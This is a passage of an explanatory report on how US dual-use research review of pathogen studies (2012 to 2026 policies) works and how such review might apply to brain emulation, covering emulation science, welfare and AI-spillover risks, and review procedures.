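# Dual-use research review as a model for overseeing brain emulation

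## What is brain emulation, and what would a review be looking for?

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and their causal activity at a chosen level of detail. Neuroscientists have so far tried it, in simplified form, on worms, fish larvae, fruit flies and pieces of rodent brain. Dual-use research review screens scientific projects that could do serious harm as well as good, and the United States has used it for biology since 2012. A similar review of brain emulation would look for the risk that an emulation could suffer and the risk that the work could speed up the development of more powerful AI.

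### Emulations, simulations and maps

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target by any means. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes. The survey's example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. It can copy the writer's style and opinions, but when asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

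Ordinary AI counts as simulation under this distinction. A language model starts from random numbers, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, without anyone measuring a brain. Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that even the "neural networks" of AI have very little in common with brain tissue.

An emulation project has three parts. The first is mapping the brain's wiring after the animal has died. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use AI software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

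Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. They usually add a gene that makes neurons glow when active, then film the glow through a microscope. The recordings provide information the map lacks, such as how often a neuron fires and in response to what, and researchers later use them to test the finished model.

Programmers then build and run the model. They give each neuron a set of equations, connect the neurons according to the map, and tune the unknown values until the simulated activity resembles the recordings. Ideally, they also attach a simulated body so that the model's outputs change its next sensory inputs.

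A connectome is therefore one ingredient of a brain emulation, and an experiment on the worm *C. elegans*, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far it falls short by itself. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on single neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

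### Where the work stands in late 2026

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons, and give the position in autumn 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About 50% | 136 neurons; crawls towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; checking under way | 70–80% | A simple visual circuit that can steer a robot fish |
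| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | About 1% | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | About 52,000 detailed neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Close to 0% | 86 billion simplified neurons, with estimated wiring |

Work on the fly has advanced the most since then. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, which *Nature* published on 8 June 2026. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners.

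Cost explains much of the gap between fly and mouse. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, and recent zebrafish work costs about $100. Schons estimates that mouse neurons cost more than $1,000 each. They are bigger and branch more, so checking a single complex one can take a person 40 hours, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Mapping a whole brain would therefore cost about $14 million for a fly, at the zebrafish rate, and more than $70 billion for a mouse. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If that includes a map of the whole brain, the price per neuron would have to fall at least 70-fold.

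A fall of that size is conceivable. According to Schons, processing a scan of a mouse brain on 1,000 GPUs (chips also used to train AI) would have taken 226 years in 2022. Better algorithms and chips had cut this to a year or two by late 2025. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, notes that the fly brain map took hundreds of scientists six years, and that researchers expect a mouse brain map to take another 10 to 15 years.

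Recording is harder, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can follow single neurons only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse sooner will have to use the shape, wiring and chemistry of its neurons to infer how they behave. Zanichelli and colleagues list this inference as an unsolved problem.

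For humans, even storage is an obstacle, because a full map would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a few percent of all the world's digital storage on some estimates. Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in China has still run a human-sized model, with 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, 120 times slower than real time. The team had no human wiring map, so it estimated the connections partly from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain. The model's predicted brain activity matched Feng's moderately well. The model is a feat of computing, but it is much further from an emulation in its wiring than the fly models are.

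Above all, these models all lack plasticity. In a living brain, connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with experience, which is how animals learn. Zanichelli and colleagues make full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, one of the minimum conditions for calling a model an emulation, and none of the models in the table meets it. A few other models, such as the Blue Brain Project's model of a piece of rat cortex, include short-term changes in the strength of connections. Plasticity is hard to model partly because a connectome is a snapshot of a dead brain and does not contain the rules that governed how its wiring changed. To work out those rules, researchers would need brain maps from many animals with different histories, and nobody can afford to map even one mouse brain.

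Neuromodulators are mostly missing too. These chemicals shift whole circuits from one state to another, as when an animal becomes hungry or alarmed. Background activity is also mostly missing. In the leading whole-brain fly model, a neuron stays silent until something stimulates it.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats banana beside a flickering model of its brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim, and Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further, writing "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

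Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team joined three published models, one each of the fly's brain, visual system and body. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the brain model in 2024. Shiu, who co-authored the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, is now Eon's head of engineering. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a map of the real fly brain's wiring. Each neuron is a very simple unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold.

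The model brain and virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When a leg touches sugar in the virtual world, the program activates the matching taste neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from brain to body, and converts their activity into instructions such as go forward, turn, groom or feed. Controllers trained beforehand to imitate real fly movements carry out these instructions. The fly's new position changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

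The brain model selects a behaviour and the controllers perform it. A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and roughly 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord coordinate its leg movements. Eon reads only a handful of the descending neurons and omits the nerve cord. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each of those neurons affects the body. Eon calls the visual system's activity, which is prominent in the video, "somewhat decorative". Learning, plasticity and hormonal changes are largely absent. Hunger, mating and recent experience change how a living fly responds to the same taste or touch, and Eon's fly has little that corresponds to them.

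Critics focused on how little the brain model had to do. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward) would have produced much the same video. To test a related idea, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team connected a model of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. The fly walked after they trained a network between the two by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia adds that a random network might also work, and Shiu concedes that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

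Brunton's set-up may not match Eon's exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its parts, while Eon's post describes links that people chose by hand. Either way, simulated walking is very weak evidence about the brain behind it.

There is better evidence for the 2024 brain model, which had no body. Shiu and colleagues fitted a single number, the overall strength of a connection, and then compared the model with experiments on living flies. Of its 164 predictions, 91% were correct. Most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already knew well, so the model may not be as accurate for the rest of the brain. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a proper test has to check whether the model's internal circuits reproduce known biological patterns of activity. A review committee would need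 the same kind of evidence, because it couldn't identify what a model was from a video or from the word "emulation" in a grant application.

### The two risks

Welfare risk is the chance that an emulation can have bad experiences and that the research causes them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary laboratory, OpenMind, which by 2080 has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is preparing its first human emulation. It expects to work out the "cognitive kinks" as it did before, by trial-and-error changes to the wiring and other settings. This method is bound to produce faulty versions, and if the emulation can feel, those versions may be confused or in pain. Real projects would be under pressure to work the same way, since nobody can record enough of a large brain to set the unknown values in advance. Medical research could also cause harm, because a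 model good enough to test treatments for depression might have to reproduce depression. None of this shows that present models feel anything. When hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency in September 2026, some onlookers worried about torture. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

Capabilities spillover is knowledge or tools from emulation research that make other AI systems more powerful. Some people in the field see this as a reason to do the research. Schons hopes that engineers will mine brains for the general-purpose algorithms that evolution has produced, and learn how a fly does so much on so little energy. Spillover could begin with work like the male fly's connectome, which neuroscientists made to study flies. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) presents it to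 AI developers as a ready-made network of about 166,700 neurons that they can modify, benchmark and compare with artificial designs. There is little evidence so far of an actual gain. Mineault reports that the fly that played the video game Beat Saber had overlearned one track and could not cope with others. Zanichelli and colleagues mention another hoped-for benefit of spillover, which is that AI built more like a human brain would be easier to align with human values.

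### Dual use, and why a review might go in stages

Research is "dual use" when the same knowledge can be used for both good and harm. Learning how a flu virus becomes more transmissible helps people design vaccines, but it could also help someone start an outbreak. Spillover fits this pattern fairly well, but welfare risk fits it less well because the harm would occur in the experiment itself, however the results were later used.

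Emulation research suits staged review because the field already plans to advance in stages. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to emulate worms, zebrafish larvae and flies accurately first, by measuring wiring, activity and chemistry in the same individuals. That would show which biological details matter before anyone funds a mammal emulation. They also think a successful mouse emulation would probably set off massive investment in human ones. A reviewer could therefore examine a project closely before the first whole-mouse emulation, and again before the first human one. The mouse stage should be easy to spot because it will probably need a large central facility, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

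The later parts of the work are harder to detect. Mapping takes microscopes and a great deal of money, but once the map is public, a modern laptop can run a model of an insect-sized brain. Size is also a poor guide to risk. A committee that sorted projects by neuron count would review the Fudan model most strictly, though its 86 billion neurons are crude and its wiring is estimated, and might approve a far more faithful model of a fly brain with little scrutiny.

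A brief search found no published proposal to apply dual-use review to brain emulation. The application in the later sections is this report's own, based on the policy texts.

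## How did the 2024 US policy on dual-use research work?

The 2024 policy set conditions on US government funding for biological research. Scientists had to compare their projects with a list of pathogens and toxins and a list of experimental outcomes. A project that matched both lists went to a committee at the scientists' institution, then to the agency funding the work. The most dangerous experiments also went to the department above that agency. Work on a matching project could not start until the funding agency had approved a written plan for controlling the risks.

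The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* came out on 6 May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, the President signed an executive order that led agencies to start revising or replacing it, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. This eventually led to the 2026 policy.

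### Where the policy came from

The policy's basic design goes back to a 2004 National Research Council report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, by a committee that the geneticist Gerald Fink chaired. The Fink report identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. Its proposals relied heavily on scientists to police themselves, and universities' existing biosafety committees would be the first reviewers. It also proposed a national advisory board. The government soon created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but it could only advise.

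The subject became urgent in 2011 because of a controversy over two studies of how H5N1 bird flu could spread by the respiratory route. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had funded both. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the studies raised fears that the virus might escape from a laboratory and that the published results might help someone to misuse it.

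In March 2012 the government issued its first formal policy on such research, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*. It covered 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and seven categories of experiment. If a project involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed category of experiment, the agency funding it had to decide whether it was DURC, using a definition adapted from NSABB's. If it was, the agency worked out a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. The agency could ask for changes to the experiment, ask the researchers to leave details out of a publication, classify the work or stop paying for it. Agencies had 60 days to count the projects within scope and 90 days to report how many were DURC.

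Federal officials did all of this work, and they knew the projects mainly through proposals and progress reports. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) kept the same 15 agents and seven categories but moved the first review to the universities and companies doing the research, on the grounds that they knew it best. Each institution had to set up an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five members. The institution had to report the committee's findings within 30 days and submit a draft mitigation plan within 90 days of finding that a project was dual-use research of concern.

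A separate line of policy began in October 2014, when the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. Several accidents in government laboratories had added to the worry about the flu studies. The term "gain of function" can mean any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but in policy debates it usually means making a dangerous pathogen more dangerous. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered.

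The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) provided a way to end the pause. It recommended that agencies set up a special review for any work that would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The health department did so that December. ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* describes the department's process as a review by experts from several disciplines before the government commits any money. No other agency published a process of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service.

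The 2012 and 2014 policies mainly covered information and products that someone else might misuse. The 2017 guidance covered organisms that could start a pandemic by themselves. The 2024 policy combined the two areas, as Category 1 and Category 2, and broadened both.

### Category 1: research open to misuse

A project fell into Category 1 if it involved a listed agent, if experts could reasonably anticipate one of nine listed outcomes, and if the institution or the funding agency judged the work to be DURC. The first two conditions were triggers that researchers could check against lists. The third required a risk assessment, so a project could meet the first two and still fall outside Category 1.

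The agent list was much longer than the 15 entries on the 2012 list, but the government assembled it from classifications that laboratories already used. It included every "select agent", the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal regulation. It also included all of Risk Group 4, the pathogens that cause serious or lethal disease and usually have no treatment, and most of Risk Group 3, for which treatments may exist. HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium were among the exceptions. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), an 84-page companion document, explains that several factors generally limited the risk from the exempted pathogens, such as a choice of drugs or a low ability to spread. If a pathogen had no risk group, the policy covered it if the standard safety manual recommended one of the two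 highest levels of laboratory containment.

The nine outcomes covered making a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent, more stable or easier to disseminate, and changing the hosts or tissues it can infect. They also covered making a pathogen harder to detect, harder to treat or able to overcome existing immunity. The last two were making a host population more susceptible and making a toxin stronger or producing a new one.

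For the third condition, the reviewers asked whether someone could use the project's results to do harm "with no, or only minor, modification" and so pose a significant threat. The earlier policies had set a slightly higher bar, applying only if someone could "directly" misapply the results, with "broad" potential consequences. The new wording also covered research whose results needed minor changes before they became dangerous, or whose effects would be narrower.

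Under the guidance, the IRE judged how someone could misuse the results, how easy that would be, and how bad the consequences could be. A result was more worrying if it was new, if people could exploit it soon, and if doing so required little skill or only cheap equipment. It was less worrying if good vaccines or drugs were widely available. The U.S. government described the assessment as qualitative and set no score or threshold, so two competent committees could reach different answers about the same project.

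The list strictly limited the mandatory part of the system. One worked example in the guidance concerns an experiment that might make a virus resistant to a drug still in clinical trials. Resistance to treatment was among the nine outcomes, but the virus was not on the list, so the project fell outside Category 1. The researcher in the example reports it to the IRE anyway, and the government encouraged real researchers to do the same.

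### Category 2: possible pandemic pathogens

The second category also had three conditions. The first was that the project involved a pathogen with pandemic potential, or was likely to produce one. Instead of listing these pathogens by name, the policy defined them as "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population" and probably able to cause moderate to severe disease or death. A rough benchmark for spread was that each infected person would infect more than one other on average. For severity, reviewers could look at the shares of patients who went to hospital or died.

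The definition depended on current conditions, so the same virus could meet it at one time and not at another. The U.S. government considered the original strain of the COVID-19 virus to have had pandemic potential in early 2020, when nobody was immune and there was no vaccine, but not by May 2024. The policy also covered an experiment whose starting material had no pandemic potential, if the experiment might turn it into something that did.

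The second condition was that experts could reasonably anticipate one of four outcomes or actions. Three were enhancements that made the pathogen more transmissible or virulent in humans, or better at evading human immunity. The fourth was generating, using, reconstituting or transferring an eradicated or extinct pandemic pathogen, or a previously identified PEPP. Smallpox was one of the eradicated pathogens, so handling it met this condition even without enhancement.

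Finally, the reviewers had to judge that the work could reasonably be expected to lead to the development, use or transfer of a PEPP, or of an eradicated or extinct pandemic pathogen, that might seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security. Disease surveillance, vaccine production and tests of antiviral drugs normally fell outside Category 2, but researchers had to watch for results that could bring the work into it.

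Some projects met both tests. A more transmissible virus, for example, is dangerous in itself, and the method for making it could be misused. Under the U.S. government's policy, any such project "is designated as Category 2 research", and it went through the stricter review. Its mitigation plan still had to address the risk of misuse.

Of the two risks of brain emulation, capabilities spillover resembles the Category 1 problem and welfare risk is closer to Category 2. The second comparison is inexact because a virus would be the cause of an accident, while a suffering emulation would be the victim.

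### "Reasonably anticipated"

Both categories depended on predicting the outcome of an experiment before anyone had done it. The U.S. government defined a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that people with relevant scientific expertise "would expect … to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". The definition did not require them to have high confidence that the outcome would occur, but it excluded outcomes that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

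The guidance adds that the likelihood could be well below 50%. If experts thought an experiment on pandemic flu would most likely weaken the virus but could make it more transmissible, the experiment needed Category 2 review because the less likely result would be so serious. The researcher also had to count any result the experiment was designed to test for, since a hypothesis is a kind of expectation.

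Researchers had to use their own expertise to imagine the range of views that other experts would hold, but they did not have to poll them. The government never defined "non-trivial" numerically, so a researcher who thought the chance of a dangerous result was 3% would have had to guess whether that counted. Virologists could at least look up what had happened in similar experiments with similar pathogens, as the guidance suggests.

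### One proposal, from draft to decision

Suppose a university virologist applies to NIH for a grant to study a listed pathogen, and one of the planned experiments might make it more transmissible. As the principal investigator, the virologist is responsible for the research and for the first check. The guidance recommended checking Category 2 before Category 1. At this stage, the virologist has to consider only the pathogen and the likely outcome, and others judge whether the work is DURC or involves a PEPP.

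If the project had not met both triggers in at least one category, the virologist would not have needed to tell anyone. The 2014 policy, by contrast, required researchers to notify the IRE as soon as they worked with any of the 15 agents, and the committee then checked whether one of the listed effects was likely. The 2024 policy covered many more agents but left more of the initial sorting to the researcher. The institution had to make sure that researchers did this properly, and a funding agency could ask questions about any proposal, but no outside reviewer routinely checked the projects that researchers had ruled out.

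Here both triggers are present, so the virologist flags the experiment in the grant application. NIH first puts the proposal through merit review, the ordinary assessment of scientific quality. It contacts the university about the flagged experiment only if it is considering funding the project. This order spared committees from studying proposals that would fail anyway. But it also meant that the researcher and the university already had a realistic chance of a grant when the IRE looked at the project.

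The university's IRE then reviewed the project. It could be a new committee, an existing biosafety committee with extra members, or an outside body such as a neighbouring university's committee or a commercial one. It needed at least five members, with enough expertise in biosafety, containment and other areas to assess the institution's research, and an understanding of pandemic pathogens, dual-use concerns and the relevant policies. Members with a role or direct financial interest in the project had to step aside, except to answer questions. The U.S. government did not require an ethicist, a member of the public or anyone from outside the institution. The committee had to publish its procedures but could keep minutes, individual cases and the details of mitigation plans private.

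The IRE checks both triggers and makes the third judgement, on risk. The university must tell NIH the result within 30 days of the review, even if the IRE decides the experiment belongs in neither category. NIH then verifies the decision and can overrule it. If the experiment is put in a category, the virologist can appeal to the university.

If the committee chooses Category 1, it has 90 days from that decision to work with the virologist on an assessment of the risks and benefits and a draft risk mitigation plan. The plan lists the people responsible, the dates and details of the reviews, the risks, and what the university will do about each risk. The university might change the design of the experiment, add safety or security measures, or test beforehand whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against the new strain. The plan also covers publication, with options ranging from publishing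 everything at once, through leaving out certain details or sharing them only with selected people, to publishing nothing.

NIH then had a further 90 days, "to the extent practicable", to review the assessment and the plan. The experiment could not start until NIH had decided that the potential benefits justified the potential risks and had approved the plan. If the university and NIH both used all their time, the process would take about six months from the IRE's decision. Merit review and the committee's own deliberations took additional time, and the policy set no deadline for either.

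The table shows who took part at each level, under the policy's requirements.

| Reviewing body | What it reviewed | Expertise required | Lowest rank of official making the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRE at the institution | Categories 1 and 2 | Biosafety, containment, dual-use risks, risk management and the relevant policies | None; the committee advised and drafted |
| Funding agency's review body | Category 1 | Science, biosafety, biosecurity and national security, ethics | Senior Executive Service, the top management tier of the civil service |
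| Department's review body | Category 2 | All of these, plus medical countermeasures, law enforcement, public health preparedness and policy, biodefence and the select agent rules | Assistant Secretary, or a deputy chosen by that official |

### The extra review for Category 2

If the IRE had instead found that the virologist's experiment might produce a PEPP, NIH would have had to send it to the Department of Health and Human Services. Officials could not serve on the department's review body if they reported directly to the head of the part of the agency that might fund the work. As in Category 1, law enforcement and intelligence agencies had a chance to share what they knew, and so did the State Department if the research was abroad.

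The reviewers had to apply seven criteria:

- Independent scientific reviewers have found the research sound and worthwhile.
- An assessment of the overall risks and benefits has found that the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
- The investigator and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents, lapses and security breaches.
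- The reviewers expect the researchers to communicate the results responsibly.
- The form of funding lets the government or the institution oversee the work and manage its risks throughout.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

A project had to meet all seven criteria. The third was the most demanding in principle, because it could rule out an experiment whose benefits outweighed its risks if a safer one would work as well. The seventh gave reviewers wide discretion. The policy named some values for them to consider, including avoiding harm, justice, respect for persons and scientific freedom, but let them decide how to weigh these against each other.

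The department's reviewers could recommend funding, refuse to recommend it, or recommend it only if the researchers changed some experiments or added safeguards. If the proposal failed the criteria, they had to recommend against it. But the U.S. government's guidance left the funding decision with the agency, which had to give the reviewers at least 72 hours' notice before starting to release the money. The department had to record any substantial departure from the recommendation. The main check on an agency that ignored the advice was that a senior official had to sign.

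The extra level of review also depended on how the government was organised. NIH is part of a department, so a Category 2 proposal there went to a separate body higher up. The National Science Foundation has no department above it, so the policy treated it as both agency and department.

### After approval

After approval, researchers had to send the funding agency a progress report every year for Category 1 research and every six months for Category 2 research. The IRE had to evaluate each mitigation plan at least once a year and change it if necessary. The government also planned to phase in laboratory inspections, depending on the money and legal powers available.

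The investigator's most important continuing duty was to halt further work if a project moved into either category partway through. Biological experiments often produce surprises, so this could happen even to a project that had needed no review at the start. The investigator then had to notify the agency and the institution, and go to the IRE for the assessments the project had not needed earlier. For Category 2 projects, the department's reviewers could define in advance what would count as an unexpected result, such as a rise in virulence above a certain level, and could meet again if it occurred.

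Institutions had to report any failure to follow the policy within 30 days of learning about it. The funding agency could then suspend, limit or end the project's funding. It could also withhold money from other life sciences research at the same institution, so one laboratory's violation could lead to other laboratories losing their grants. Agencies had to send the White House a yearly report on the Category 1 and 2 projects they had funded. The public would get a joint annual report on the types of Category 2 experiments, without details of individual projects.

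In a declared or potential biological emergency, a cabinet secretary whose department funded the research could exempt all proposals on a particular pathogen or toxin from Category 1 review, Category 2 review or both. The secretary first had to find that the research was urgently needed for the response, that an effective response required suspending the rules, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. A waiver lasted 180 days, and the secretary could renew it as often as needed. Other safety laws continued to apply.

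### Computer models and private money

According to the guidance, the policy did not cover in silico research, which is done entirely by computation. The U.S. government recognised that computational models, including AI, could contribute to dual-use knowledge. It encouraged institutions to review any model that could directly enable the design of a PEPP or a new biological agent or toxin, regardless of who funded the model. Researchers could ask the same questions about misuse as they would for a laboratory experiment, then decide how much to publish. All of this was voluntary, and the government acknowledged that best practices were still being developed.

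The exclusion arose because every category of research that triggered review began with a pathogen or toxin, and a program contains neither. Programs were excluded even though the policy's definition of the life sciences included bioinformatics. A review of brain emulation that copied this scope clause would examine the laboratory work of mapping and recording a brain but leave running the emulation to voluntary oversight.

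The other main limit was that the policy applied through funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) points out that policies of this kind do not have the force of law. They bind a university or company because it accepts them as terms of a grant or contract. The select agent rules, by contrast, rest on statutes, and the government can fine people for breaking them, but they cover only certain pathogens and toxins.

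The policy's effect on privately funded work depended on whether the institution also received federal money. If it did, agencies with the legal authority were supposed to require it to confirm that it also reviewed its non-federally funded Category 1 and 2 projects, and to report the number of those projects each year. The 2014 policy had been firmer. It applied to any US institution that received federal life sciences funding and worked with a listed agent, even if the work itself was privately funded, and it required the institution to notify NIH of its review results.

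An institution with no federal life sciences funding had no obligations under either policy, though the government "strongly encouraged" it to set up similar procedures. This was a large gap, since the Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

Foreign laboratories with US grants for Category 1 or 2 research also had to follow this process. If a laboratory could not form a suitable IRE, the funding agency could act as one. Barring exceptional cases, the government refused to fund such research in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. Laboratories in those countries could still do the same experiments with their own money.

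## Why did the US replace that policy in 2026, and with what?

The Trump administration replaced the 2024 policy because it thought oversight of dangerous pathogen research was too weak. Under the new policy, the government refuses to fund the riskiest experiments, whatever pathogen they involve, and sends borderline ones to a single national board. Everyone who applies for a federal life sciences grant must state in writing whether the work falls into either group.

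### From the order to the new policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), on 5 May 2025. In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing "dangerous gain-of-function research" with too little oversight, and of funding life sciences research in China and other countries where the United States could not expect biosafety rules to be enforced. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

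Two days later, on 7 May, NIH stopped taking applications for such research, in NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). A second *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, dealt with projects already under way. NIH would end its support for those in "countries of concern" such as China, or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The order had allowed for exceptions, but NIH said it would not accept requests for any. Grant holders had 12 days to search their own work for projects that NIH had missed. The agriculture department (USDA) made a similar demand in its *Notice*, with a spreadsheet due on 27 June.

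The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. OSTP approved one on 20 July 2026 and the administration released it on 28 July, almost eleven months late. NIH's suspensions stayed in place throughout. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the new rules, 40 projects were paused.

### Which rules applied in between

The order only directed OSTP to "revise or replace" the 2024 policy, so the policy stayed in place during those 14 months, until a replacement arrived. However, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) says the order rescinded it, and COGR (2025), an association of research universities, calls it "now-revoked".

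This made little practical difference, because the policy could bind a laboratory only through each agency's grant terms. NIH had published its terms in January 2025. It withdrew them on 7 May, one day after they were due to start, and referred to the 2024 policy as "proposed". USDA also announced that the order superseded USDA's version.

By 9 May only NIH had told institutions how it would carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A UCSB campus newsletter, *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*, reported that the University of California had advised its campuses to keep following the university's version of the 2024 rules for any funder that had not withdrawn them.

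The older policies seem to have filled the gap. The 2024 policy was meant to supersede them, but *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, still listed the DURC policies and the 2017 guidance as part of the federal framework in January 2026. The new policy then replaced all these policies. The 2024 policy remained official until 20 July 2026, but it never governed research funded by NIH or USDA and had at most a patchy effect elsewhere.

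### Seven outcomes and no list of agents

The new policy is only 12 pages long. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dangerous gain-of-function research is work on a biological agent that aims for one of seven outcomes, produces one or carries a "substantial risk" of doing so, and that could do serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

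- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules)
- disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing the hosts or tissues it can infect
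- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that the order's version of this list resembled the outcomes in earlier policies. The main change is that the new policy has no accompanying list of agents. A "biological agent" can now be any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. The U.S. Government describes this as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

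Without a list to screen out the less dangerous pathogens, researchers have to rely on the test of harm to society. The U.S. Government defines this harm as substantial damage to a critical system such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. The release of hazardous information can also count. Applying this test takes more judgment than checking whether a pathogen was on the 2024 list, because a virologist has to estimate, for example, whether an experiment might overwhelm hospitals.

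The 2024 policy exempted the tuberculosis bacterium from its agent list, so work on it could not have fallen into Category 1. Yet Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, which may be why so many of their projects matched one of the seven outcomes. NIH paused the projects under the order's definition, which covers only research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome. The new policy's definition is slightly broader because it adds the "substantial risk" wording.

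### Where the ban begins

The U.S. Government bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research after the independent third-party review body (ITPRB) has reviewed it. This second category covers research that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The policy distinguishes the two categories by the difference between a "substantial risk" and something that "could potentially" happen, but it defines neither phrase.

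It does define a third phrase, "has the potential", which appears in several of the instructions to researchers. The definition is almost word for word the one that the U.S. government gave for "reasonably anticipated" in 2024, and it also relies on a "non-trivial likelihood" without giving a number. A researcher who couldn't tell in 2024 whether a 3% chance counted still can't tell. A wrong guess then meant a missed review, but now it could also mean taking federal money for work that the government has banned.

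### The virologist's proposal under the new rules

Suppose the virologist from the previous section, who wants to do an experiment that might make a pathogen more transmissible, applies to NIH under the 2026 policy. If the experiment is designed to increase transmissibility and could do serious harm, NIH cannot fund it. If an increase is merely possible, the virologist and the university's IRE write a short analysis of the risks and benefits before applying. When NIH is considering funding the proposal, the virologist and the IRE add a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, and NIH sends both to the ITPRB.

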